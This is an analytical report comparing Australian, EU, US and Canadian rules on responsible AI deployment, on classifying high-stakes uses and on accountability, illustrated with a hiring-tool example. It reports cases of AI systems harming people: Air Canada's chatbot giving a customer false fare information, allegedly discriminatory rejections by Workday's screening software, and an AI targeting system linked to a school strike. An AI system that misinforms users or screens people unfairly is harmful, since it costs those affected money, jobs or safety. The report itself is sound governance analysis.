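# Organisational practices for responsible AI deployment and how far they cover high-stakes uses

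## What responsible deployment asks of an organisation

Responsible AI deployment is the work an organisation does to keep control of the AI systems it uses and to answer for their effects on people. Governments, standards bodies and regulators describe that work in much the same terms. They say an organisation needs to make someone accountable for each system, identify whom it may affect, estimate the risks, test it, monitor it in use and be able to stop it. It also needs to give people the system disadvantages a way to object. This advice covers every use of AI, including drafting emails. It matters most in high-stakes uses, which can seriously affect a person's rights, livelihood, health or safety, but it is much less clear that the advice is strong enough for those uses.

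*Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), from the Australian government's National Artificial Intelligence Centre, sets out the usual practices more briefly than most such guidance. It uses the definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Inference separates AI systems from ordinary software, where programmers write out the rules. The developers of an AI system set an objective, choose data and run a learning algorithm. This produces a model whose rules nobody wrote and which even the developers may struggle to read. The full system consists of the model together with databases, filters, a user interface and sometimes other tools.

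Deployment means making a model or system available in a particular working environment for particular uses. After buying a licence, the organisation has the harder work of connecting the system to its existing software and routines, testing it on the intended task, writing rules for the staff who will use it and setting up a way to notice when it goes wrong.

### Developer and deployer

A developer builds an AI model or system. A deployer uses one in its own work or to serve others, whether it built the system or bought it. EU law makes nearly the same distinction but calls the developer a provider. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu quotes the definition of a provider as someone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The German engineering association VDE quotes the definition of a deployer as a person or body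 that uses a system "under its authority", excluding personal, non-professional use. One organisation can hold both roles, as when a bank trains its own credit model and uses it to decide whom to lend to.

For example, an employer might advertise a job, receive 1,000 applications and buy a tool to rank them. A recruiter works from the ranked list and makes the final choice. The company that made the tool is the developer, the employer is the deployer, and the recruiter is the human who can overrule the tool. The applicants had no say in this arrangement and may not know that the tool exists.

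An employer that buys a ranking tool from a reputable supplier is still responsible for how it uses the tool, even though it did not build the tool and probably cannot see inside it, because the risk depends heavily on the use. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre gives the example of ChatGPT, which one firm might use to draft marketing emails and another to assess job applications. An editor can discard a clumsy email, but a bad assessment can deny someone an interview. The risk also depends on staffing. The Centre treats a chatbot that answers simple questions during business hours, with an employee watching, as a low-risk use, and the risk grows when the chatbot runs day and night, unsupervised, on harder questions.

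The developer does not know which jobs the employer will fill with the ranking tool, what questions are on the application form, how far down the list the recruiter reads, or whether anyone checks the applicants at the bottom. For general-purpose models, the Centre calls it impossible to evaluate every use in advance. The employer decides how to use the tool, so it has duties that no supplier can perform on its behalf. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), the forerunner of the guidance, states that leaders "cannot delegate or outsource accountability" for how their organisation deploys AI. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Essential AI practices* adds that someone inside the organisation must understand how the system works and how it could cause harm, even when a third party provides it.

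A deployer often lacks the knowledge to meet that demand, and the department conceded in 2024 that deployers may not fully know or control the factors that make a system risky. Much of the deployer's duty is therefore to ask the supplier for information. Under the guidance, buyers should request the test methods and proof of testing, and check that the supplier's tests match their own criteria for accepting the system. Developers should share known limitations and audit findings "while protecting commercially sensitive information". That exception could let developers withhold what the employer most needs to know, such as how the ranking tool weighs a career gap. An employer that cannot get an answer can take that into account when deciding whether to buy.

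The line between developer and deployer is not always clear in practice. An employer that retunes the ranking tool on its own past hiring decisions may also have become a developer; the Centre notes that this can depend on how much it customises the tool. If an update to the personnel software adds a ranking feature, the employer is a deployer from the day a recruiter uses it, even if nobody chose to buy a ranking tool. The case is harder when a recruiter pastes applications into a public chatbot without telling anyone, because it is debatable whether the chatbot is under the employer's authority. But the use is plainly not personal, and the applicants bear the same risk.

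### The six practices

The guidance comes in two versions, one called Foundations for organisations at an early stage and a longer one for specialists and riskier uses. Both contain the same six practices. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre separates actions that an organisation takes once, for the whole organisation, from actions that it repeats for each system and use. The Centre's current website places governance frameworks, roles, the AI register and supply-chain accountability at the organisation level and other actions at the system level, and every practice includes actions at both levels.

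| Practice | Across the organisation | For each system and use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide who is accountable | A senior leader owns AI governance; a written AI policy | A named person answers for the system |
| 2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Channels for complaints and challenges | A study of whom the system may affect, and how |
| 3. Measure and manage risks | A risk tolerance; a screening process that flags risky uses | A risk assessment, with controls to match |
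| 4. Share essential information | An AI register; a policy on telling people about AI | Notice to the people concerned; the system's limits; explanations of outcomes |
| 5. Test and monitor | Data and cybersecurity rules that extend to AI | Tests before use; monitoring afterwards |
| 6. Maintain human control | Training for overseers; fallbacks for critical functions | A person able to pause, override or shut down the system |

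An organisation's risk tolerance is the level of risk it has decided in advance to accept. Its AI register lists the AI systems it uses, including those built into other products, and records each system's purpose, owner, risks and review date.

Each use needs its own checks, so one chatbot licence with three uses needs three sets. An employer could complete the middle column of the table, with a policy, a responsible executive and a register, and still use an untested tool to rank 1,000 applicants. Nearly everything that matters to those applicants is in the right-hand column, which also takes more work because it has to be done again for every new use.

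Foundations divides each practice into steps for "getting started" and "next steps". An organisation starts with an impact assessment, a complaints channel, risk screening, testing, monitoring and human oversight. Later, it names an accountable person for every system, assesses the risks of each use, investigates incidents, explains outcomes to the people they affect and trains overseers. This order is sensible for marketing emails but awkward for the ranking tool, because the recruiter reviews its output from the first day, before receiving the training that would make the review useful. The organisation therefore relies heavily on risk screening to identify the uses that need extra attention before it treats them like all the others.

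The Centre asks for more when the stakes are higher. Automated monitoring may be enough for a low-stakes application, while high-stakes decisions could require human review, and both the complaints channel and the explanation should be proportionate to the seriousness of the outcome. But the six practices set no fixed standard, so unless a regulator has set a limit, the employer decides how many wrongly rejected applicants would be too many.

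### How the list took shape

The practices grew out of the lists of ethical principles that governments and companies issued in the late 2010s. Australia's list has eight: human, societal and environmental wellbeing; human-centred values; fairness; privacy protection and security; reliability and safety; transparency and explainability; contestability; and accountability. Such lists name values but don't specify who should do what. In 2023, two documents began to supply procedures: the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Australian texts draw on both.

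The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard on 5 September 2024. It contained ten "guardrails": accountability, risk management, data governance, testing and monitoring, human oversight, disclosure to users, ways to challenge outcomes, openness along the supply chain, record-keeping and engagement with stakeholders. The department wrote the standard mainly for deployers, who made up most of the Australian businesses using AI and had said they needed the most help.

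The department told readers that the standard also indicated what future legislation might look like. The government was then consulting on mandatory guardrails for what it called high-risk settings, and nine of the standard's ten voluntary guardrails closely matched the proposed ones. Under the tenth, organisations were to engage their stakeholders, whereas the mandatory version would have required a conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the rules. The text often uses the word "must", although nobody could enforce its requirements.

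On 21 October 2025 the Centre reduced the ten guardrails to six practices and extended the guidance to developers. Technical experts and firms already advanced in AI had valued the old standard as a framework, but most others, especially small firms, wanted something shorter that they could act on. The Centre says it carried over every practice, and it published a table tracing the old actions to the new ones. Data governance and testing were merged into "test and monitor". Disclosure, supply-chain openness and much of the record-keeping moved to "share essential information", and the ability to challenge a decision is now covered mainly under "understand impacts".

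The 2024 guardrail on records was meant to let third parties assess compliance. Foundations instead recommends documentation so that the organisation can audit and review its own governance, and suggests considering third-party testing for uses that need extra attention. The longer version still calls for a register detailed enough to support future conformance assessments, and for clear test records that external auditors can use.

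Six weeks later, the government decided to rely on existing laws rather than impose the mandatory guardrails planned as the legal counterpart to the six practices. *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* (Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall, 2025) described the decision as a "major reversal", while *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) reported it as a pause. *Keep Australians safe* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), part of the national plan, presents the six practices as a way to encourage responsible adoption.

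### Four sources of duty

The employer with the ranking tool may encounter a practice as voluntary guidance, as part of a certifiable standard, as a binding rule or as a term in a supplier contract. The wording may be almost identical in all four, but they differ in who checks compliance and what happens if the employer does nothing.

Nobody checks compliance with voluntary guidance, and ignoring it carries no penalty in itself, but ordinary law still applies. An Australian employer whose ranking tool disadvantages older applicants may breach anti-discrimination law whether or not it has read the guidance. Its directors' personal duty of care and diligence under the Corporations Act extends to governing AI risks. Poor risk management can also amount to negligence if the organisation failed to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. A court might plausibly look to published guidance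 when deciding what was reasonable, though the guidance creates no new duty.

A certifiable standard is also voluntary, but it consists of requirements that an outside auditor can check. ISO/IEC 42001 is the main one for AI. The certificate covers an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, roles and review cycles.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets binding rules, enforced by a regulator, for deployers of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes AI used in employment. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Where it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think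 the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace, and a deployer that uses one to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people.

Most of that list resembles the Australian guidance, but European employers do not have to comply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 deferred the duties for many high-risk AI systems, including those used in employment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date for those systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Australian privacy law is due to impose a narrower rule sooner, requiring transparency about some automated decisions from 10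 December 2026.

A supplier contract is often an employer's only practical way to get test results, warning of updates and help after an incident, and both Australian documents tell deployers to include terms covering these. A small firm buying a standard product probably has little power to negotiate them. The contract binds only the employer and the software company, so a clause that makes the supplier pay for mistakes does not make the employer less answerable to the applicants it rejected.

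The four differ in how they handle evidence that someone tested the ranking tool before it was used on real applications. Under the guidance, the employer should ask the supplier for proof and run its own test. An auditor for the standard would look for a process that ensures this happens. A contract can oblige the supplier to hand over its test results. Article 26 does not expressly require the deployer to test the tool beforehand, and its duties to monitor and suspend begin only with use. On this point, the voluntary list is more demanding of the employer than Article 26.

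## Which uses count as high-stakes

An organisation that screens its AI uses for risk needs criteria for deciding which are high-stakes. The EU AI Act lists high-risk purposes. Under US federal policy, the classification depends on how heavily a decision relies on the AI's output. Canada's federal government uses a score to assign each system one of four levels, while Australia's guidance provides questions for organisations to use in making their own judgement.

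Five features affect how serious a use is. Four describe the harm a mistake could do: how badly it affects each person (severity), how many people it reaches (scale), whether anyone can undo it (reversibility), and how poorly placed those people are to cope with it (vulnerability). The fifth is the degree of automation, meaning how much happens without a person stepping in, which affects the chance that somebody catches a mistake in time.

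A use can have one of these features without the others. If the employer's ranking tool wrongly rejects an applicant who needed the job, the harm is serious and hard to reverse once someone else has started work. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre also raises the problem of scale, because a biased shortlisting tool could reject hundreds of qualified candidates before anyone notices. An AI system that gives one patient a wrong diagnosis affects far fewer people but may do far worse damage.

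### Four definitions

Annex III of the EU Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list includes AI intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates", and AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. AI also counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. The duties for products start in August 2028, eight months after those for listed uses, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

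The list in Annex III is exhaustive, so a harmful use missing from it is not high-risk under that annex. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count housing benefit as an essential benefit but exclude tax relief, although they accept that tax relief may also support people financially. An error over tax relief could cost a family as much as an error over housing benefit.

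Being on the list does not settle the matter, because Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a listed system that meets any one of four conditions. The system must be intended to do one of the following:

- perform "a narrow procedural task", such as sorting documents into fixed categories;
- "improve the result of a previously completed human activity", such as tidying the wording of a finished appraisal;
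- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform "a preparatory task" for an assessment, such as indexing files.

The exemptions exist because such systems are considered not to materially influence the decision. The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies, records its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. A system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate traits such as their reliability or performance at work, can never be exempt. The high-risk duties do not apply to the provider or deployer of an exempt system, but regulators can reverse the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

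US policy classifies AI by the decisions it informs. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually known as M-25-21, sets the test for federal agencies and was issued by Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following: civil rights and privacy; access to education, housing, credit, employment and similar programmes; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; and strategic assets.

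The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use, including hiring, patient diagnosis and eligibility for benefits. Agencies must presume that AI in these categories is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for what they do. An official can rebut the presumption in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary of the reasons. The memorandum does not define "principal basis". The word "a" suggests that decisions can also rest on other evidence, but the memorandum does not specify how much weight the AI output must have.

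Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments. It covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace the official's judgement, including software that follows hand-written rules, which M-25-21 leaves out. A department fills in a scored questionnaire that sets an impact level from I to IV. At level I, the effects on people's rights, health or economic interests are slight, "reversible and brief". At level IV, they are very high, irreversible and perpetual. The department's duties increase with the level, which seems to reflect how risk works better than a single cutoff between serious and ordinary uses would.

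The Australian guidance groups its questions under six attributes of a system: technical architecture, purpose, context, data, autonomy and design. The questions include whether the output has "a legal or significant effect on an individual", whether the system affects people with extra legal protection (such as children), whether the data fail to represent the people concerned, and whether the system works without meaningful human oversight. Each "yes" indicates more risk. The organisation then sets up its own triage in line with its risk tolerance.

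The National AI Centre's *AI screening questions* (2026) provides a ready-made list of seven questions. If the answer to any of them is "yes", the organisation should consider consulting senior leaders or a governance committee before detailed planning. This catches too many uses. One question is whether the system handles any personal or confidential information, and another is whether it is based on a general-purpose language model, so an assistant that drafts letters to customers gets a "yes" on both. The Centre wants to keep minor uses from overwhelming the process, and its example of a minor use is a chatbot that processes restaurant bookings. But bookings normally include names and phone numbers, so that chatbot also gets a "yes". Organisations may adapt the questions, and most would probably have to.

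The definitions differ in which of the five features they use.

| Feature | EU AI Act | US M-25-21 | Canada's directive | Australia's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Reflected in the choice of listed uses | A legal, material, binding or significant effect | Sets the level | A legal or significant effect |
| Scale | Not used | Not used | Counts effects on communities | Asks about autonomous action at scale |
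| Reversibility | Not used | Not used | Helps set the level | Asks directly |
| Vulnerability | Not used | Not used | Part of the questionnaire | Asks directly |
| Automation | Can support an exemption | The output's weight matters; human oversight does not | Part of the questionnaire | Asks directly |

The "not used" entries for the EU refer only to how a particular system is classified. When the Commission changes the list itself, Article 7 of the Act requires it to weigh scale, reversibility and vulnerability. The EU has therefore made most of the judgement in advance. An employer can look up "recruitment" and get a definite answer, but the list omits uses that are unusually dangerous for reasons its drafters did not anticipate.

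### Hard cases

The table below applies each definition to four uses. The US and Canadian columns show the result if a federal body runs the system, because neither policy binds private firms. An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal, often over many steps and with tools.

| Use | EU AI Act | US M-25-21 | Canada's directive | Australia's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant-ranking tool; a recruiter makes the final choice | High-risk | High-impact if the ranking is a principal basis for the choice | Covered, because assisting counts; the score sets the level | Flagged |
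| General office assistant used to summarise benefit files | Possibly exempt if it only summarises and the official reviews the files; high-risk if it recommends an outcome | Depends on how far the official relies on the summary | Probably covered if the summary feeds the decision | Flagged |
| Chatbot asked about symptoms | High-risk if it performs emergency triage or is a medical device that needs outside assessment; otherwise uncertain | High-impact if an agency bases diagnosis or treatment on it; otherwise uncertain | Probably outside unless it helps decide who gets a service | Flagged |
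| AI agent with payment rights | Outside Annex III for ordinary refunds; high-risk if it grants or reclaims public benefits | Presumed high-impact for benefit decisions; probably not for routine invoices | Probably covered for benefits, not for routine invoices | Flagged |

Australia's column has the same entry for all four uses. This is reassuring for applicants and patients, but an organisation can't use it to decide which use deserves its attention first.

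Whether a symptom chatbot counts as high-stakes depends largely on who makes the decision. The European Commission treats a chatbot as high-risk if it sorts people contacting emergency mental health services by urgency. Someone who asks a general chatbot about chest pain and then stays at home has not used such a system, and no official has made a decision about them. The US presumption applies to an agency's decisions or actions, and the Canadian directive applies to administrative decisions. These definitions fit decisions that institutions make about people much better than decisions people make themselves on a chatbot's advice, even though a wrong answer could still be fatal.

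Annex III has no entry for moving money, so the payment agent that refunds customers stays outside it, however large the sums and however hard they are to recover. Yet an agent may repeat a mistake many times before anyone looks. Australia's questions cover this risk, and their examples include agents that act across several systems and actions that nobody can reverse. If an agent serves a purpose listed in Annex III, the Commission's draft treats its linked actions as one system, so a provider can't avoid the listing by splitting an eligibility decision into small modules that each look procedural.

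### When a person formally decides

Under the Commission's draft, a supplier cannot take a listed use off the list by arguing that its tool only advises a human decision-maker, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose. In one of the draft's examples, recruiters are free to override a tool that ranks applicants, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. Another example is a background-checking tool that labels applicants by risk. Human review is formally part of the process, but employers may set aside "high risk" applicants before anybody opens their files.

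Vought likewise allows a use to be found high-impact with or without human oversight. But a footnote adds that AI can be part of a decision process in one of the presumed categories without being high-impact if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision. An agency can therefore put a use outside the minimum practices by describing the output as one consideration among several. Elsewhere the memorandum accepts that risks arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision, so its threshold leaves out some uses that it recognises as risky.

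The exemption for preparatory tasks creates a similar gap in the EU. The draft exempts a system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided that the official reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Protection against a faulty summary depends almost entirely on this review, because an official who reads the reports properly will notice if the summary has left out a diagnosis. But organisations buy summarising tools to save reading time, and an official with a long queue of files may come to rely on the summary. The provider claims the exemption before the system goes on sale, when it cannot know how closely officials in a particular office will read the reports.

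The draft makes a finer distinction for emergency calls. A system that detects signs of a life-threatening emergency and helps the call-taker classify the call is high-risk. A system that transcribes poor-quality calls and picks out relevant keywords is not, because it does not evaluate the call. Yet if the transcriber misses the words "not breathing", the caller may wait as long as if the first system had missed the emergency. The draft classifies these systems by the form of their output, even though the severity of an error depends on how the call-taker uses that output.

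An organisation could test whether an AI output influences decisions. It could give officials a sample of files with and without the AI summary and compare their decisions, or count how often recruiters choose someone from outside the top of the AI ranking. If decisions vary with the output, the AI is influencing them, regardless of the written procedure. Neither M-25-21 nor the Commission's draft requires such a test before a use is left out of the high-stakes category. The case for requiring one is strongest where an organisation wants to use human review to justify applying fewer safeguards.

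### When a general tool drifts into a serious use

A public body might buy an office assistant for drafting letters and minutes. Some months later an official uses it to summarise a benefit claim, then to list the claim's weaknesses, and finally to suggest an answer. Nobody has bought a new system or approved a new project, but the last use would count as evaluating eligibility under the Commission's draft.

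EU classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. If the provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft treats those uses as part of its purpose. The assistant could therefore be covered even though its provider never mentioned benefits. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising encourages the uses it excludes.

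The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed multi-purpose systems are high-risk, and warns that it "may set a high bar" for providers. The objection has some merit, since an assistant that thousands of organisations use only for letters could carry the full set of duties because a few might use it on benefit claims. But without the presumption, a provider could profit from serious uses while disclaiming them in its terms. The draft may still change, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

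Under Article 25, a deployer can take on the provider's obligations if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This makes sense for a department that deliberately reconfigures the assistant to assess claims. It is less clear how the rule applies when one official changes the assistant's use by typing a different question. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes along the supply chain.

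Australia's screening form covers a "proposed AI use case", so it misses drift, where people start using a tool for something nobody proposed. Its question about tools that adapt easily beyond their intended use does identify the products most likely to drift. An organisation also needs to screen a tool again when it gains access to new data, a new group of users or permission to act. It needs to list each use separately in its AI register, because an entry of only "office assistant, low risk" would still describe the product accurately if officials were using it to refuse people money.

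### National security and military uses

These definitions leave out some of the most serious uses. The EU Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a product sold to both an army and a police force is still subject to the Act when the police use it.

M-25-21 does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, a statutory category that includes systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. It also exempts the intelligence agencies from its rules on high-impact AI, though it encourages them to follow the practices. Its list of presumed high-impact uses includes attack or active defence that could seriously injure people, but the exclusion for national security systems removes much of what that entry would otherwise cover. The excluded systems are subject to other policies,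 separate from the minimum practices that bind the rest of the government, and Vought points to the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how much can fall within the exclusion. Maven, an AI-enabled military system from the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), in Newsweek, describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

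Choosing targets at that speed is a high-stakes use by any of the five features. The harm is death, which is irreversible and can reach many people, and the victims here were children. The degree of automation is disputed. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. As with the recruiter and the ranking tool, the fact that a human makes the final decision does not show how much the system shaped it.

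M-25-21's minimum practices directly address outdated information by requiring agencies to assess whether their data are good enough for the purpose and to watch for changes in the data once the system is in use. That does not mean these civilian rules would have saved the school. Without the Pentagon's findings, the public cannot judge whether the military made comparable checks on Maven or whether anyone acted on the results.

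## Accountability: who must answer for a system

Once an organisation has classified a use as high-stakes, someone has to answer for it. Three words for this overlap in everyday speech but have different meanings here. The people *responsible* for a system run it. The *accountable* person must explain and justify what the system does, and has authority to change or stop it. A court or regulator can order a *liable* party to pay compensation or a penalty.

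Different parties can be responsible, accountable and liable for the same system. With the applicant-ranking tool, the recruiter and the supplier's engineers are responsible for the daily work, the head of recruitment may be accountable for the tool, and the employer is liable if the rankings discriminate unlawfully. Suppose the recruiter never opens the bottom 900 applications because the head of recruitment allowed an hour for the whole job. The recruiter did the work badly, but the head of recruitment has to answer for the time limit, and the employer pays if an applicant wins in court.

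### What makes an assignment real

The National Artificial Intelligence Centre tells organisations to name people accountable for the use of every AI system, for testing, for third parties' use of AI, and for handling complaints and requests for redress. It also tells them to define the competence and authority each person needs and to provide the resources, because a named person may otherwise know little about the system and be unable to switch it off.

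The owner also needs information. Even a competent, senior owner who sees only the supplier's monthly summary will not learn that the ranking tool marks down applicants with career gaps.

The power to stop a system is probably the easiest of these conditions to check. An organisation can ask whether the owner could switch the tool off halfway through a hiring round. If the owner would first need permission from a director whose targets depend on the tool, the director is the real owner and the register should list the director.

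In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, Sharma describes organisations that offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Sharma looks instead for a named reviewer, their decision authority, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. These observations come from about a dozen assessments by a consultant who sells them, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

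### Owners, committees and the register

Larger organisations usually divide accountability for AI among several roles. A senior owner, normally an executive, sets AI policy and budget and answers to the board. Each system also has its own owner, who knows how staff use it and can suspend it. A governance committee drawn from legal, security, personnel and business teams reviews risky proposals. US federal policy M-25-21 requires large agencies to have a chief AI officer and a governance board.

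If the ranking tool turned out to reject older applicants, its owner would suspend it. The senior owner would decide whether to keep the supplier and would inform the board, and the committee would check whether other tools had the same fault. A committee can pool knowledge that no single owner has, but it is much worse at answering for a decision, because every member can say the group agreed. It makes sense for a committee to approve a use, but one person should still own it.

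The AI register links these people to specific systems. Besides the usual details, a useful entry for the ranking tool would record the supplier, the features the employer has switched on and the criteria it has set. If the owner changes jobs, a successor has to take over the entry before they leave. A blank in the owner column is worth finding because it means nobody answers for a system already in use.

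Compiling the list can be the hard part. When Sharma asks a room to name every AI system in use, people offer three or four obvious ones, and then someone from personnel mentions a screening tool that is being piloted. Article 26 of the EU AI Act does not mention an inventory, but deployers can hardly meet its log-keeping duty for systems they have forgotten about.

### What a contract can move

A contract can pass much of the work and some of the cost to the supplier, but the employer keeps its own duties.

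| Matter | What the contract can do | What the employer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Oblige the supplier to test the tool and share the results | Show that the tool works on its own applicants |
| Updates | Require notice, and a way to switch off new features | Decide whether to keep using the changed tool |
| Oversight | Provide training, logs and controls | Appoint people with the competence and authority to intervene |
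| Complaints | Oblige the supplier to help explain a score | Answer the applicant |
| Compensation | Make the supplier reimburse the employer | Meet any valid claim by the applicant |

Sharma also says of Article 26 that a supplier's certificates do not replace the deployer's own evidence of how it used and monitored the system. That evidence may be harder to get than a buyer expects. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, describes a dispute involving the personnel software company Workday over its bias tests of one screening feature. A US court ruled in May 2026 that the tests were legally privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. An employer that had relied on those tests could have nothing to show a court. A buyer should therefore obtain results it is free to disclose, or the right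 and the means to test the tool itself.

The product can also change after the purchase. Workday bought HiredScore in 2024, and the court treated HiredScore's features as part of the same platform. A contract signed before such an acquisition may describe a tool that the employer no longer has. The employer needs a record of which features were on and when.

Suppliers of general-purpose models also place conditions on customers. Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy requires a qualified professional to review outputs in areas including law, healthcare, finance and employment before anyone relies on them, and requires customers to disclose that they use AI. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bars customers from giving tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, and from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and credit without human review.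 Google's December 2024 policy requires human supervision of automated decisions in such areas when they could damage people's rights.

These terms make the customer responsible for review, although the supplier usually can't see whether a reviewer is qualified or reads the output. Anthropic's extra requirements apply to consumer-facing outputs, so it is unclear whether they cover a ranking that only a recruiter sees. A customer that breaks the terms may lose access to the model, which gives an employer a reason to follow them. But a rejected applicant is not a party to the terms and probably has no remedy under them.

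### Air Canada answers for its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had suggested Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Employees later said the airline did not allow this.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from an agent, servant or representative, including a chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently gave inaccurate information through the chatbot, and that Moffatt relied on the information and lost money. The tribunal awarded Moffatt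 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

Moffatt v. Air Canada was a small claim, and the tribunal applied ordinary negligence law to a false statement on a company's own website. The decision settles little about harder cases, where a customer misuses a chatbot or a supplier's update introduces the error. It also concerned only liability, so the tribunal did not need to establish who at Air Canada was supposed to check the chatbot's answers. A firm can pay such an award without ever making anyone responsible for those checks.

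### Whether Workday is liable as well

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether a supplier can be liable alongside its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

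US anti-discrimination statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. In a 2024 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a supplier can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting candidates. She contrasted this with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over forty. The spreadsheet maker is not an agent because it takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

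Her main reason was that otherwise nobody might be liable. She asked Workday to imagine a supplier that deliberately built a tool to screen out graduates of historically black colleges and sold it to employers who did not know its purpose. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers would fail unless they knew. If the law did not cover the supplier either, applicants could not sue anyone for intentional discrimination.

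At that stage the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true. She dismissed his claims that Workday intentionally discriminated. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

The agency argument has a weakness over control. Under common law, an agent acts subject to the control of the party it works for, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Lin herself observed that Mobley had not alleged tight control by the customers. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that an employer keeps the right of control even if it rarely uses it, since it can override a result, audit the outputs, disable a feature or end the contract. This seems right where the employer can actually use those powers. It is less convincing where the employer cannot tell what the tool is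 doing, because it then cannot know when to use them.

Chang also argues that Lin's theory still holds after two federal changes. In June 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and in January 2025 the federal employment regulator withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. Chang thinks the theory never depended on the regulator's support, because it rests on the common-law meaning of the word "agent" in the statutes.

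In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective of applicants aged forty and over. Workday had disclosed about 1.1 billion processed applications for the period. The collective includes only people whose applications went through Workday's AI features. Strydom notes that it excludes anyone screened solely on criteria an employer had chosen. In June 2026 Lin ruled on the claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held Workday would be liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable.

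The case is still undecided. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse a wider class action and to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In the filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, Workday says that it "made none of the decisions" at issue, and that for most of those 15,000 people there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison shows little by itself, because most unsuccessful applicants get rejection or silence, and the question is whether the feature made those outcomes more likely for older people.

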